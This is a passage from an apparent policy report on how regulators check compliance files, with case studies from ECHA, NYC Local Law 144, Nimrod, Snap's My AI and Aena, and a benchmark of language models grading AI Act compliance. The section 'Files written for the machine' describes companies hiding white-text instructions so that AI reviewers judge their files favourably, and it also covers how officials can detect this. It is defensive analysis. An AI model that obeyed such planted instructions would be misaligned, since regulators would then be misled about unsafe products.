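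Between 2009 and 2013, 122 of the 175 randomly selected dossiers, or 70 percent, lacked information that the law required. Among all 1,348 checked dossiers the share was 66 percent, so ECHA found gaps slightly less often in the dossiers it had picked for a reason. But the random checks covered the whole dossier, while many of the others covered only one item, so the difference doesn't mean that the selection criteria failed.

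A fairer comparison uses only full checks. Among those ECHA closed in 2013, 12 of the 22 random checks (55 percent) and 28 of the 48 concern-driven checks (58 percent) found a deficiency. The numbers are too small to show a difference, and they leave out cases still in progress. When most dossiers have deficiencies, no selection method can greatly raise the share of checks that find one. Selection can still affect how serious the deficiencies found are, which these counts don't measure.

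ECHA warned against applying its combined figure to the whole database, since it had chosen many dossiers in order to find problems. A rough estimate from the 175 random dossiers alone is that between 63 and 76 percent of the dossiers in the pool they came from had at least one gap, allowing for sampling error. ECHA was concentrating on high-volume substances at the time, so that pool was probably not the whole register. A gap means only that required information was missing, not that the substance was unsafe.

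Later percentages are harder to interpret. The first row of this table comes from ECHA, and the others come from Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), the Food Packaging Forum and the consultancy CIRS Group.

| Year | Checks | Checks that led to a request for more data |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 928 | 566 (61%) |
| 2016 | 183 | 168 (92%) |
| 2018 | 286 | 211 (74%) |
| 2020 | 271 | 240 (89%) |

From 2015 ECHA gave priority to substances with suspected gaps in the most important data, and it cautioned that the rising share (first two rows) did not indicate the quality of dossiers in general. An authority that improves its targeting will report more faults even if companies are doing better work, and without a random sample it can't tell whether a rise comes from better targeting or worse dossiers.

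In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) must check from 5 to 20 percent. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) justifies the increase on the grounds that a significant number of dossiers probably broke the rules, and adds that 20 percent was realistic given ECHA's resources. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach 20 percent for substances registered at 100 tonnes a year or more, and has until the end of 2027 for smaller volumes. It must give priority to dossiers that meet certain criteria, "but not exclusively", so it may still draw some at random. The European Commission (2019) had announced a plan for ECHA to screen every dossier and then check at least 30 percent of the substances.

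The legal news site JD Supra reports that ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21 percent, by the end of 2023. ECHA did not read every dossier in full, because one check of shared data counts for every company that relies on it. In 2023, 301 checks covered more than 1,750 registrations. A legislator who sets a percentage for AI files would have to decide what counts as one file. For example, if fifty employers each write a DPIA for the same hiring software, a careful reading of the supplier's test report would help an authority judge all fifty.

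REACH also shows that checks can be a weak deterrent when failing one has few consequences. When ECHA finds that information is missing, it sends the company a draft decision and closes the case if the company then supplies the information. It closed 121 cases this way in 2013. ECHA cannot fine companies because only national authorities enforce its decisions. A company that saved €100,000 by leaving out a study mainly risked having to pay for the study later. In the earlier calculation, the fine would be close to zero for a company that cooperated once ECHA had found the gap, so checking more files would add little deterrence.

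### Random inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared random selection with officials' own judgement. The state's pollution regulator had too few inspectors for the plants it supervised and normally decided for itself where to send them. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual regime.

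Each plant in the first group was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the project. That averages about three inspections a year. Teams of an environmental engineer and a scientist carried out the inspections. The regulator could not choose which plants in the group received the extra visits.

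The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random visits were poorly targeted. They used the experiment to build a statistical model of how the regulator chose plants and how plants responded. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten visits. In simulations with the model, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. But the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

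This is good evidence against spending most of a small budget on random checks, but it applies only partly to files. The threefold advantage comes from a simulation, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants. The regulator's staff had technical training and had been visiting these plants for years, whereas an authority new to AI has no such experience. An inspector can also measure a chimney's emissions, while a reviewer with only the file sees what the developer chose to write. The experiment measured how much pollution fell, not the value of what random checks reveal about plants nobody would otherwise have visited.

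### Selection under the AI Act

AI authorities will have some freedom in choosing which files to examine. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also covers AI systems and requires authorities to choose their checks by risk, considering the product's hazards, the company's record of breaches, and complaints and other outside information. Neither that law nor the AI Act sets a minimum share of high-risk files that an authority must examine. Authorities can still settle their selection rules before the high-risk duties begin.

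The Gujarat result and ECHA's practice both support using most of the available time for targeted checks and a small share for random ones. At a small authority, that share may cover too few files to be useful. Britain's chemicals regulator completed only 13 dossier checks in 2025, 6 of which led to requests for data, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*. If an AI authority examined 20 files a year and chose 14 percent of them at random, as ECHA once did, it would have about three random files. Even if all three were sound and its reviewers missed nothing, up to 63 percent of the remaining files could be faulty.

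Small authorities could pool their samples. If each of the 27 Member States read four extra randomly drawn files a year, the 108 files would be enough to estimate, to within about nine percentage points, the share of all files that reviewers would judge faulty. The authorities would have to draw from each national list in proportion to its length, or weight the results afterwards, and agree on what counts as a faulty file. The estimate would describe the EU as a whole, not any one country.

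## Reading a risk assessment without an engineer

Desk review means examining a file without testing the system it describes. A lawyer or a general inspector can do much of it, because many faults in a risk assessment are errors in reasoning or record-keeping. For example, a reviewer who reads a cited test report can usually tell that it is the wrong one without understanding how the software works.

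Britain's nuclear inspectors use a method that also suits reading an AI risk assessment without an engineer. Operators of nuclear sites must write a safety case, a document arguing that their plant is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) that a safety case sets out the "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence". For example, the claim might be that a filter stops radioactive gas, the argument explains why it would, and the evidence is a test in which it did. The Military Aviation Authority's manual *MASSC Issue 3* gives an example of the same structure for military aircraft. A reviewer of an AI risk assessment can follow the trail for each safeguard and note the page where it stops.

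### Working through one entry

The entry below comes from the file of an imaginary company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The company launched the software on 20 April.

| Item | What the company wrote |
|---|---|
| Risk | The software may rank applicants with career breaks too low |
| Severity and likelihood | Serious, unlikely |
| Safeguard | A recruiter reviews every rejection |
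| Evidence | Annex C, fairness test |
| Remaining risk | Low |
| Version | 3, dated 14 May |

The reviewer has already checked that the file contains every part the law requires, and now checks the entry against the same list, which includes foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee that a busy recruiter might approve rejections without reading them, but the company has written nothing about this.

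Next the reviewer checks the evidence cited for the safeguard. Annex C compares the shares of men and women that the software shortlisted. It has no data on career breaks or recruiters, so it is a real test, but not of the safeguard. Such a mismatch is easy to overlook because the annex exists and someone has signed it. To support the safeguard, the company would need records showing that recruiters read rejected applications and overturn some of the decisions. The reviewer can also estimate how long this work would take and ask who does it. If a customer rejects 2,000 applicants a week and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours a week.

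The rating has to follow from the reasons the company gives. The company described this harm as serious but unlikely and rated it low, but its own scoring grid, elsewhere in the file, rates such harms medium. It also gave no figure, comparison or past experience to support "unlikely", and the reviewer can see that without knowing the true likelihood.

Earlier versions may explain the rating. In version 2, dated 2 March, the company listed the same safeguard and rated the remaining risk medium. It lowered the rating after the launch without adding a safeguard or a test. There may be an innocent reason, such as data from the first customers. But version 2 was current when the company decided to sell, so the reviewer should judge the launch by that version.

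Last, the reviewer compares the entry with what the company has told other people. On its website, the company promises customers "hiring without manual screening". Its terms of use make customers responsible for the results but don't oblige them to review rejections. Both undermine the only safeguard in the entry. Other useful documents include the company's listing in the EU register, papers for investors and filings with regulators abroad. The reviewer should save dated copies of web pages before contacting the company, because it may edit them.

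The reviewer has found that the company's own documents do not support a "low" rating, which is enough to justify questions. This does not show that the software treats people with career breaks unfairly.

A real file may have a hundred such entries. A reviewer short of time can start with serious harms that the company rated low because of a safeguard, since those ratings depend most on the evidence. The reviewer can also look for admissions of weakness. *Safety cases*, the current guide from the nuclear regulator ONR, tells inspectors that a safety case should identify its own uncertainties and potential weaknesses. If a company admits none in several hundred pages, it probably didn't look for any.

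### What New York City's reviewers missed

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose between job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias and must post a summary online. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the group selected most often to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, which an official can check with a calculator.

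The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work up to June 2025. The department had examined the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Someone without technical training could check the public posting and much of the auditors' independence.

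If all 17 problems were real and included the one the department found, its staff recognised about 6 percent. If they recognised faulty files at the same rate and 10 percent of files were faulty, they would have to open roughly 500 files, rather than 29, for a 95 percent chance of recognising a faulty one. The true rate is uncertain because the Comptroller's staff counted potential problems, and several may concern the same company. The department declined to investigate all of them fully, Timko and Schmidt write, so it is unclear how many were violations. Even if only five were, including the one the department found, its staff missed four.

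The sample of 32 companies was also unrepresentative. The department took them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted bias audits, so the sample excluded employers that had ignored the law and posted nothing.

The department acknowledged that it had little technical expertise, and it had arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department did not consistently ask for that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. According to DLA Piper, staff also judged potential violations without consulting the technology office or using the department's own Enforcement Workbook, and the Comptroller attributed the poor reviews to this. The problem was therefore partly that staff did not routinely use the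 help available to them. An authority in the same position could require staff to complete the workbook and record the technical office's answer before closing a file.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But neither its reviews nor the complaints it received were likely to produce such evidence. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

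Since then the department has gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Someone would have to repeat the Comptroller's comparison using new companies to find out whether the department's reviewers have improved.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had very probably reached a hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had recently written a safety case meant to identify such hazards. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes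 the inquiry's judgement that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified" (executive summary in Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The hot pipe, Hazard H73, was both open and unclassified. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not say how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable".

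The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed employee to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions and approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Its approval made matters worse by giving the impression that someone had checked the document. A reviewer who finds an independent expert's signature should ask which documents the expert read, when, and what the expert objected to.

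Anyone who opened the reports could have counted the hazards marked "Open". A generalist could also have asked what new evidence justified classifying a previously unclassified hazard as tolerable. But only someone with engineering knowledge could have recognised, unprompted, that refuelling in the air could bring fuel into contact with that pipe.

The people who wrote the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. The developer of a popular AI product could easily do the same, reasoning that millions of people use it and few have complained.

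Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, was a barrister. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, he criticised safety cases for being long, using obscure language and assuming safety in advance, and audits for looking only at process. He urged people to keep asking "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?", questions a lawyer can ask as well as an engineer. His success is weaker evidence for using generalist reviewers than it looks, because he had two years, a team, and help from NASA, the American military and British safety regulators, and he knew from the start that the aircraft had burned.

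### Language models as reading aids

Reviewers miss things partly because the files are long, and a language model can read a long file in minutes. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models judge compliance with the AI Act. Real technical documentation is mostly confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems in eight areas, including hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and each of the rest towards a particular breach.

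Six people with legal training, some of them still students, scored the excerpts for probable compliance on a scale of 1 to 5, with three people scoring each excerpt. They also rated the excerpts' realism, with a median of 4 out of 5. Ten language models then scored the excerpts in the same way, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the median human score.

Their main measure was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.863, and was within one point of the human median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. o3 mini scored lowest, at 0.624, and was far too lenient, scoring 54.2 percent of the excerpts above the human median and 1.7 percent below it. A regulator should worry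 more about leniency than harshness, because a lenient reader lets faulty files through. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but its other scores got worse.

All ten models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. But a higher score would mean less than it seems, because the human markers often disagreed. One excerpt about credit scoring received marks of 1, 5 and 5. The median was 5, so a model that also gave it a 1 lost points, even if the marker who gave the 1 had noticed something the other two missed.

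The excerpts are also easier to assess than real files. A reviewer normally has to search hundreds of pages and work out which article applies, whereas the models were given a short text and the relevant article. GPT-4.1 mini was also instructed to portray a breach, so the excerpts generally contained signs of it, which would be missing from a real file if the developer had left out a failed test.

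A regulator can test its own readers more directly by planting faults in copies of old files that experts have already checked. For instance, it can delete a test report or lower a rating without giving a reason. It can then count how many faults its staff find, how many a model finds, and how often each raises a false alarm. This gives a detection rate for each type of fault, and the test doesn't require an engineer unless the planted faults are technical.

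Language models are most useful for work that a person can check quickly. A model can list every safeguard with the page of its supposed evidence, mark each change between two versions, or explain a statistical term. The reviewer can then check the pages it cites. Asking the model for an overall verdict is riskier, because checking the verdict requires reading the whole file. The authority also has to run the model somewhere that keeps companies' trade secrets confidential.

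### Files written for the machine

Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good result from such tools. A company can get that result without being dishonest if it gives each draft to a language model, asks what a regulator would object to and revises until the model lists no more objections. Some of those revisions will be real improvements, such as carrying out a test the company notices is missing, but others will change only the wording. The regulator's model, especially if it is the same one, will then flag few problems with either kind.

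A dishonest company could go further and hide instructions in the document, for example in white text on a white page, to make any AI model that reads it judge it favourably. Officials can catch crude attempts by converting the file to plain text and searching it. They can also use several models and keep their questions secret, but models tend to miss the same things, and companies will learn the questions over time.

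A company can tailor its risk assessment to a regulator more easily than it can tailor documents it wrote for other readers. The company in the invented example could easily rewrite its risk entry, but to make its advertising match, it would have to tell customers that someone must read every rejection, which makes the product less attractive. So a model that compares the file with advertisements, contracts and support pages is harder to fool than one that only grades the file.

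A regulator can also ask how the company wrote the risk assessment. ONR now expects nuclear operators to be open about where they used AI in a safety case, including for drafting text and compiling arguments. This matters because a language model can write a fluent justification for any rating, so good prose has become weak evidence that anyone thought about the risk. Asking won't expose a company that lies about its use of AI.

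### What desk review can and cannot detect

Suppose the company in the example corrects everything. Annex C now describes a trial in which recruiters reviewed 500 rejected applicants with career breaks and agreed with the software in 490 cases. The rating follows from the grid, the dates precede the launch, and the advertising mentions human review. A careful reviewer would find no remaining gaps, contradictions or unsupported claims, and would pass the entry.

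The trial may still be worthless. The company may have picked applicants whom any recruiter would reject, or run the trial four times and reported the best result. It may also have invented the numbers, and if it did so consistently, the tables will add up and the documents will agree. An engineer would be more likely to ask how the company chose the 500 applicants, but could not tell from the file whether the trial took place. When an entry like this passes, the authority should record that it found no fault in the documents, not that the safeguard works.

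## Questioning the developer and ruling on the answer

A reviewer who finds gaps in a file normally asks the developer about them before the authority rules. This is fair, since a gap may have an innocent explanation. It is also the easiest way for an authority without engineers to learn more, because the people who built the system have to explain it. But a developer can often answer by writing a better document, and the authority must then decide whether anything about the product has changed.

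The best-documented case is British. In February 2023 Snap, the American company behind Snapchat, launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's language models. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, spent about a year questioning Snap about its DPIA. Articles 35 and 36 applied because the UK kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (21 May 2024) records the exchange in unusual detail.

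### How the ICO obtained Snap's DPIA

Snap released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023. In March it asked the ICO for a meeting and put the chatbot on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after Snap had opened My AI to all its UK users. The ICO then asked informally for Snap's answers to eight questions the regulator had published about generative AI, and later for the DPIA. Snap would not share the DPIA at that stage, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating, and offered to answer the eight questions first.

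On 19 May the ICO issued an information notice, a legally binding demand, for every version of the DPIA. Snap sent one version on 26 May and three earlier ones, with redactions, on 31 May. The ICO insisted on unredacted copies and on the supporting documents listed in the DPIAs. Snap objected that it had removed only confidential links to internal resources, which it did not consider material, but it sent unredacted copies on 5 June. Snap has since explained that the supporting documents contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments, so the ICO had good reason to insist on them.

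| Version | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Three days before the launch to subscribers |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Six days before the launch to all UK users |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The day of the ICO's formal notice |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | The day of Snap's first reply to the notice |
| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | 47 days after the ICO's provisional findings |

Only the first two versions could have informed a decision to launch. If the ICO had relied on the version that Snap sent first, it would have judged the launch by a document written three months afterwards.

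On 23 June the ICO told Snap that it was investigating possible breaches of Articles 35 and 36, and demanded more documents about the launch. Snap's papers included a daily log of problems with My AI's answers. The ICO cited this log when it found that My AI was processing data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Staff write such a log for their own work, so a company cannot easily tailor it to a regulator.

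### The provisional findings

On 6 October 2023 the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings and a proposed order and invites a reply. The ICO provisionally found that the first four versions of Snap's DPIA for My AI fell short on all four elements that Article 35 requires, and that Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch. The order would have stopped Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had confirmed in writing that a revised DPIA complied with the law.

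Several of the faults were ones that a careful reader could find without technical training:

- Snap rated the likelihood and severity of each harm in single words and gave no reasons.
- It wrote that the risks were "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the two versions from before the launches listed no extra safeguard for them.
- It claimed that internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking users' conversations, without explaining what the policies were or how they worked.
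- It relied on an on-screen warning against sharing sensitive information, and later took the warning off that screen without explaining why.

An official could discover the last of these by opening the app and comparing the screen with the DPIA. Other findings required more understanding of the technology, including the complaint that Snap had not considered how a chatbot changes what people reveal about themselves. But the ICO supported its point about public concerns with a *Financial Times* article and a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, both of which a generalist could have read.

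### A "high" rating that Snap called a mistake

All four versions rated the risk to teenagers as high even after Snap had accounted for its safeguards, and marked that risk as "accepted". A high residual risk triggers the duty of prior consultation, and Snap had not consulted the ICO.

Snap replied that the rating was an error. A senior executive signed a witness statement, with a formal declaration that it was true, saying that staff had concluded in meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023 that the risk to child users was medium. The first DPIA recorded this wrongly, and the team carried the mistake into the next three versions without noticing. The Commissioner observed that this fitted poorly with Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation. He therefore found no breach of Article 36.

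The explanation may well be true. People often copy mistakes from one version to the next, and a company trying to avoid the regulator would be unlikely to write "high" four times. But the statement came from an interested party more than seven months after the meetings, and the decision cites no minutes or other record from February 2023 to support it. Also, if staff had concluded that the risk to teenagers was only medium, something must have lowered it, yet the first two versions listed no safeguard specifically for teenagers.

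A regulator that receives such an answer can ask for evidence that is hard to create afterwards. It can request the meeting notes and invitations, the document's edit history with comments, and the slides shown to whoever approved the launch. It can also ask two attendees to describe the discussion separately. A lawyer can do all of this. These checks matter because a company that can correct its own rating with a signed statement has even more control over whether it must consult.

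### What the ICO accepted

Snap sent a fifth version of the DPIA on 22 November 2023, and its executives and lawyers appeared at a hearing on 14 December. The ICO sent further questions in January, and Snap answered them in February.

The new version was far more thorough. It described step by step what data Snap shared with OpenAI and with Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It discussed seven risks, giving the reasons for each rating, the safeguards and their expected effect, the remaining risk, and the alternatives that Snap had rejected. A separate part covered teenagers, using the 15 principles of the ICO's code for online services that children use. Snap rated some risks to teenagers as high before safeguards, but none afterwards.

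In May 2024 the Commissioner ruled that this version complied with Article 35, so he had no grounds for an order. He relied mainly on the depth of the description and analysis. This follows from the legal standard, which he took from a 2019 High Court judgment about police use of facial recognition. Under that judgment, a controller must exercise reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry, and fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. A regulator applying this standard can pass a DPIA without agreeing with its conclusions.

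The Commissioner acknowledged that he had left much undecided. He made no finding on whether Snap kept data for too long, or whether the legal grounds it gave for using the data were valid. He did not judge whether it was reasonable for Snap to argue that people would probably be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. Nor did he assess whether My AI complied with data protection law more generally. He made no final ruling on the four earlier versions of the risk assessment, because his finding on Article 35 applied only from 22 November 2023.

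One of Snap's main safeguards for teenagers was to send OpenAI the user's age group, so that My AI would answer suitably on subjects such as alcohol. The ICO checked that the DPIA explained this safeguard, but its decision reports no test of the chatbot, such as officials opening a teenager's account and asking My AI about alcohol. The ruling is therefore good evidence that Snap eventually assessed the risks properly on paper, but weak evidence of how My AI treated teenagers.

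### Was it a good outcome?

The ICO obtained a much better assessment 47 days after its provisional findings, and some of the changes affected users. In December 2023 Snap rewrote the on-screen notice to tell teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer. By February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. The ICO achieved this without a court case, which matters to an authority with a small staff. The order it had proposed would have required a compliant DPIA, so it became unnecessary once Snap produced one.

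Article 35 requires the assessment before the processing starts, but My AI was available for 268 days before Snap completed a DPIA that the ICO accepted, and it stayed available throughout the investigation. Between 1 March and 18 April 2023, about 35 percent of its daily users were aged 13 to 17. The ICO had also told Snap in detail what was wrong, so the fifth version of the DPIA partly reflects how well Snap's lawyers could answer those criticisms.

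Other companies may conclude that they can launch with a thin DPIA and write a proper one if the regulator asks, just as chemical companies could supply missing data after ECHA's draft decisions. But Snap faced a real threat in October 2023. It couldn't know that it would keep its UK service, and an order to switch off My AI would probably have cost it far more than a good DPIA.

The ICO could have accepted the fifth version and still ruled on the launch, for instance by issuing a formal reprimand if it confirmed its provisional findings. This would have added little work, because the ICO had already examined the earlier versions, and it would have shown other companies that correcting an assessment later does not excuse a poor one at launch.

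### Aena's facial recognition

Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), was stricter with Aena, the country's airport operator. Biometric Update reports that Aena began trials of facial recognition for passengers in 2019, at airports including Madrid and Barcelona, and registered more than 62,000 users. The non-profit Fundación Éticas and an anonymous individual complained, and Aena suspended the programme in June 2024. The AEPD still fined it €10,043,002 in November 2025. Spain's official gazette, BOE (2026), lists a single infringement, of Article 35.

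Aena had written DPIAs, but according to the law firm CMS, they did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. A controller has to explain why a less intrusive method would not be enough, and here the obvious alternative was for staff to check passengers' documents. A generalist can see whether a DPIA makes that comparison, but deciding whether facial recognition is faster or more secure takes data and probably some expertise.

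The AEPD does not seem to have studied that second question independently. In its *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, a reply to a freedom of information request, the AEPD said it had neither produced nor commissioned any report or study on Aena's system. Its staff may still have examined technical documents from Aena. The AEPD refused to release the case file, citing public security, Aena's commercial interests and trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff examined such documents or how thoroughly.

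The AEPD also suspended all of Aena's biometric processing until the company completes a DPIA, according to the Majorca Daily Bulletin's (2025) report on the ruling. The programme had stopped 17 months earlier, so the suspension only prevented a restart.

Aena (2025) said it would challenge the decision in court. It maintained that it had completed its DPIAs before each programme began, that passengers had consented, that no data had leaked and that the alleged breach was a formal one. No court ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. Aena has a point that the AEPD imposed the largest fine in its history for a fault in a document, without having to show that anyone suffered harm. But Article 35 is meant to make companies consider harm before it happens, which matters for facial data because passengers cannot change their faces after a leak.

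In September 2022 Aena had also refused an outsider's request for the DPIA of the system it was then introducing, because it said the document was still in preparation, according to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency council. Aena's reason resembles Snap's argument about a live document, though it does not prove that the earlier trials lacked a DPIA. Any company can use that argument because it can always revise a DPIA again. A regulator can avoid it by demanding the version that was current on the day the processing began.

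The AEPD has since refined its approach to necessity. *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), from the legal publisher El Derecho, reports that under the agency's new guide to biometric access control, a biometric system can still be necessary even if another method, such as a card or a code, exists. The controller has to check and document whether a less intrusive alternative would work equally well. This is fairer to controllers but harder for a generalist to review, because it requires judging figures on how well each method performs.

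### Chromebooks in Helsingør

The Stack reports that the Danish case began in 2019, when a parent in the municipality of Helsingør complained that a child had opened a YouTube account in their own name on a school Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's software. The schools also used Google Workspace, a set of online tools for email and documents. The municipality was the controller, but it had bought these products and could not inspect how they worked internally.

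In its first decision, in September 2021, Denmark's authority, Datatilsynet, criticised Helsingør for an incomplete risk assessment. It was not satisfied with what followed, and on 14 July 2022 it banned the municipality from using Google Workspace and suspended transfers of data to countries outside the EU. The EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022) lists breaches of several GDPR articles, including the duty to carry out a DPIA. Datatilsynet reconsidered the ban in August and upheld it.

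Part of the problem was that Helsingør relied on its contract with Google as a safeguard. According to the compliance firm ComplyCloud, Datatilsynet considers that a controller that does this must know what data the supplier processes and when. Helsingør's contract did not protect the data that Google could derive from the use of its products. Kjølbye (2022), in *Understanding the Danish Chromebook-case*, sees Google's unclear explanation of how it used personal information for its own purposes as the core of the dispute.

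A lawyer can notice which data a contract leaves out, but only if they know that such data exists and that a laptop's operating system and browser, as well as the program on the screen, may send information to the supplier. This case therefore took more technical understanding than the other two. Datatilsynet passed much of the work to the municipality. It ordered Helsingør to update its DPIA and document the whole "technology stack", meaning every layer of hardware and software that handled the pupils' data, according to ComplyCloud.

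After the ban, Helsingør itself identified uses of the Google products that were unlawful or whose risks to pupils it had not reduced enough. The case then expanded to other municipalities, and Datatilsynet addressed *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* to KL, the association of Danish municipalities. In January 2024 Datatilsynet (2024) ordered the municipalities to report by 1 March how they would put certain transfers of data to Google on a lawful basis, and to comply fully by 1 August. By then more than four years had passed since the parent's complaint.

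Iceland's authority examined the same Google product without waiting for a complaint. It investigated the country's five largest municipalities as part of a joint European project on public bodies' use of cloud services. According to the EDPB's *Icelandic SA*, the DPIA was among the issues in Reykjavík's case, and the authority fined the city 2 million krónur (roughly €13,000) and ordered changes.

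| | Snap, UK | Aena, Spain | Helsingør, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main defect | Unexplained ratings; few safeguards for teenagers | No adequate case that facial recognition was necessary and proportionate | Incomplete account of what data Google received and how it used it |
| Technical skill needed to find it | Little | Little, unless the authority tests the claimed benefits | Some |
| Outcome | No order or fine | €10 million fine and suspension | Ban, then orders to document and correct |
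| Product during the case | Stayed on the market | Suspended by Aena before the ruling | Banned by the authority |
| Later | The ICO accepted a revised DPIA | Aena announced a court challenge | Authority upheld the ban and later issued orders to other municipalities |

### Counting fines for faulty DPIAs

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of GDPR fines for breaches of Article 35. The largest public collection, CMS's GDPR Enforcement Tracker, held 2,685 fines with complete details on 1 March 2026, or 3,062 including incomplete entries, according to its *Executive Summary* (2026). CMS does not say how many concern DPIAs. It lists a missing legal basis, breaches of general principles and poor security as the most common reasons for significant fines, which suggests that DPIAs account for a small share. If that share were 2 to 5 percent, there would be about 50 to 130 such fines,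 but this is a guess.

Searching the tracker by article would give a more reliable count than using its violation categories, which can mislead. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's entry *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* cites only Article 35, yet the tracker files it under general data processing principles. A careful count would also separate fines that rest only on Article 35, like Aena's, from those where the DPIA was one fault among several. It would separate missing DPIAs from inadequate ones as well, because an official needs much less skill to notice that a document is missing than to judge whether it is adequate.

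Even an exact count of fines wouldn't measure the quality of DPIAs in general. Nobody knows how many DPIAs exist, so the share that led to fines can't be calculated. Authorities also see only a few DPIAs, often because someone complained. CMS found that complaints remain one of the main causes of enforcement. It also found that the true number of cases is probably much higher than its tracker shows, since some authorities publish few of their decisions.

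National habits also matter. Spain accounted for 1,071 of the 3,042 fines (35 percent) in the tracker's ranking when it listed Aena's, but Spanish organisations are unlikely to be responsible for a third of Europe's data protection failures. ElHuffPost's *España es el país de la UE que más sanciona* (2026) reports that the AEPD's president, Lorenzo Cotino, is considering a new strategy so that the authority stops "killing flies with cannon fire", and that he points out its resources have not grown.

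Counting fines also misses other kinds of enforcement. Snap paid nothing, and the Danish authority acted against Helsingør through criticism, bans and orders. *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (AEPD, 2026) describes a warning the AEPD gave a company in autumn 2026 about an AI tool it might use to screen CVs. AEPD (2026) announced warnings to two municipalities that planned video surveillance with AI functions. Warnings at the planning stage may do more for the people affected than a later fine, since a plan is cheaper to change than a finished system.

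### Before the Commission can fine a model provider

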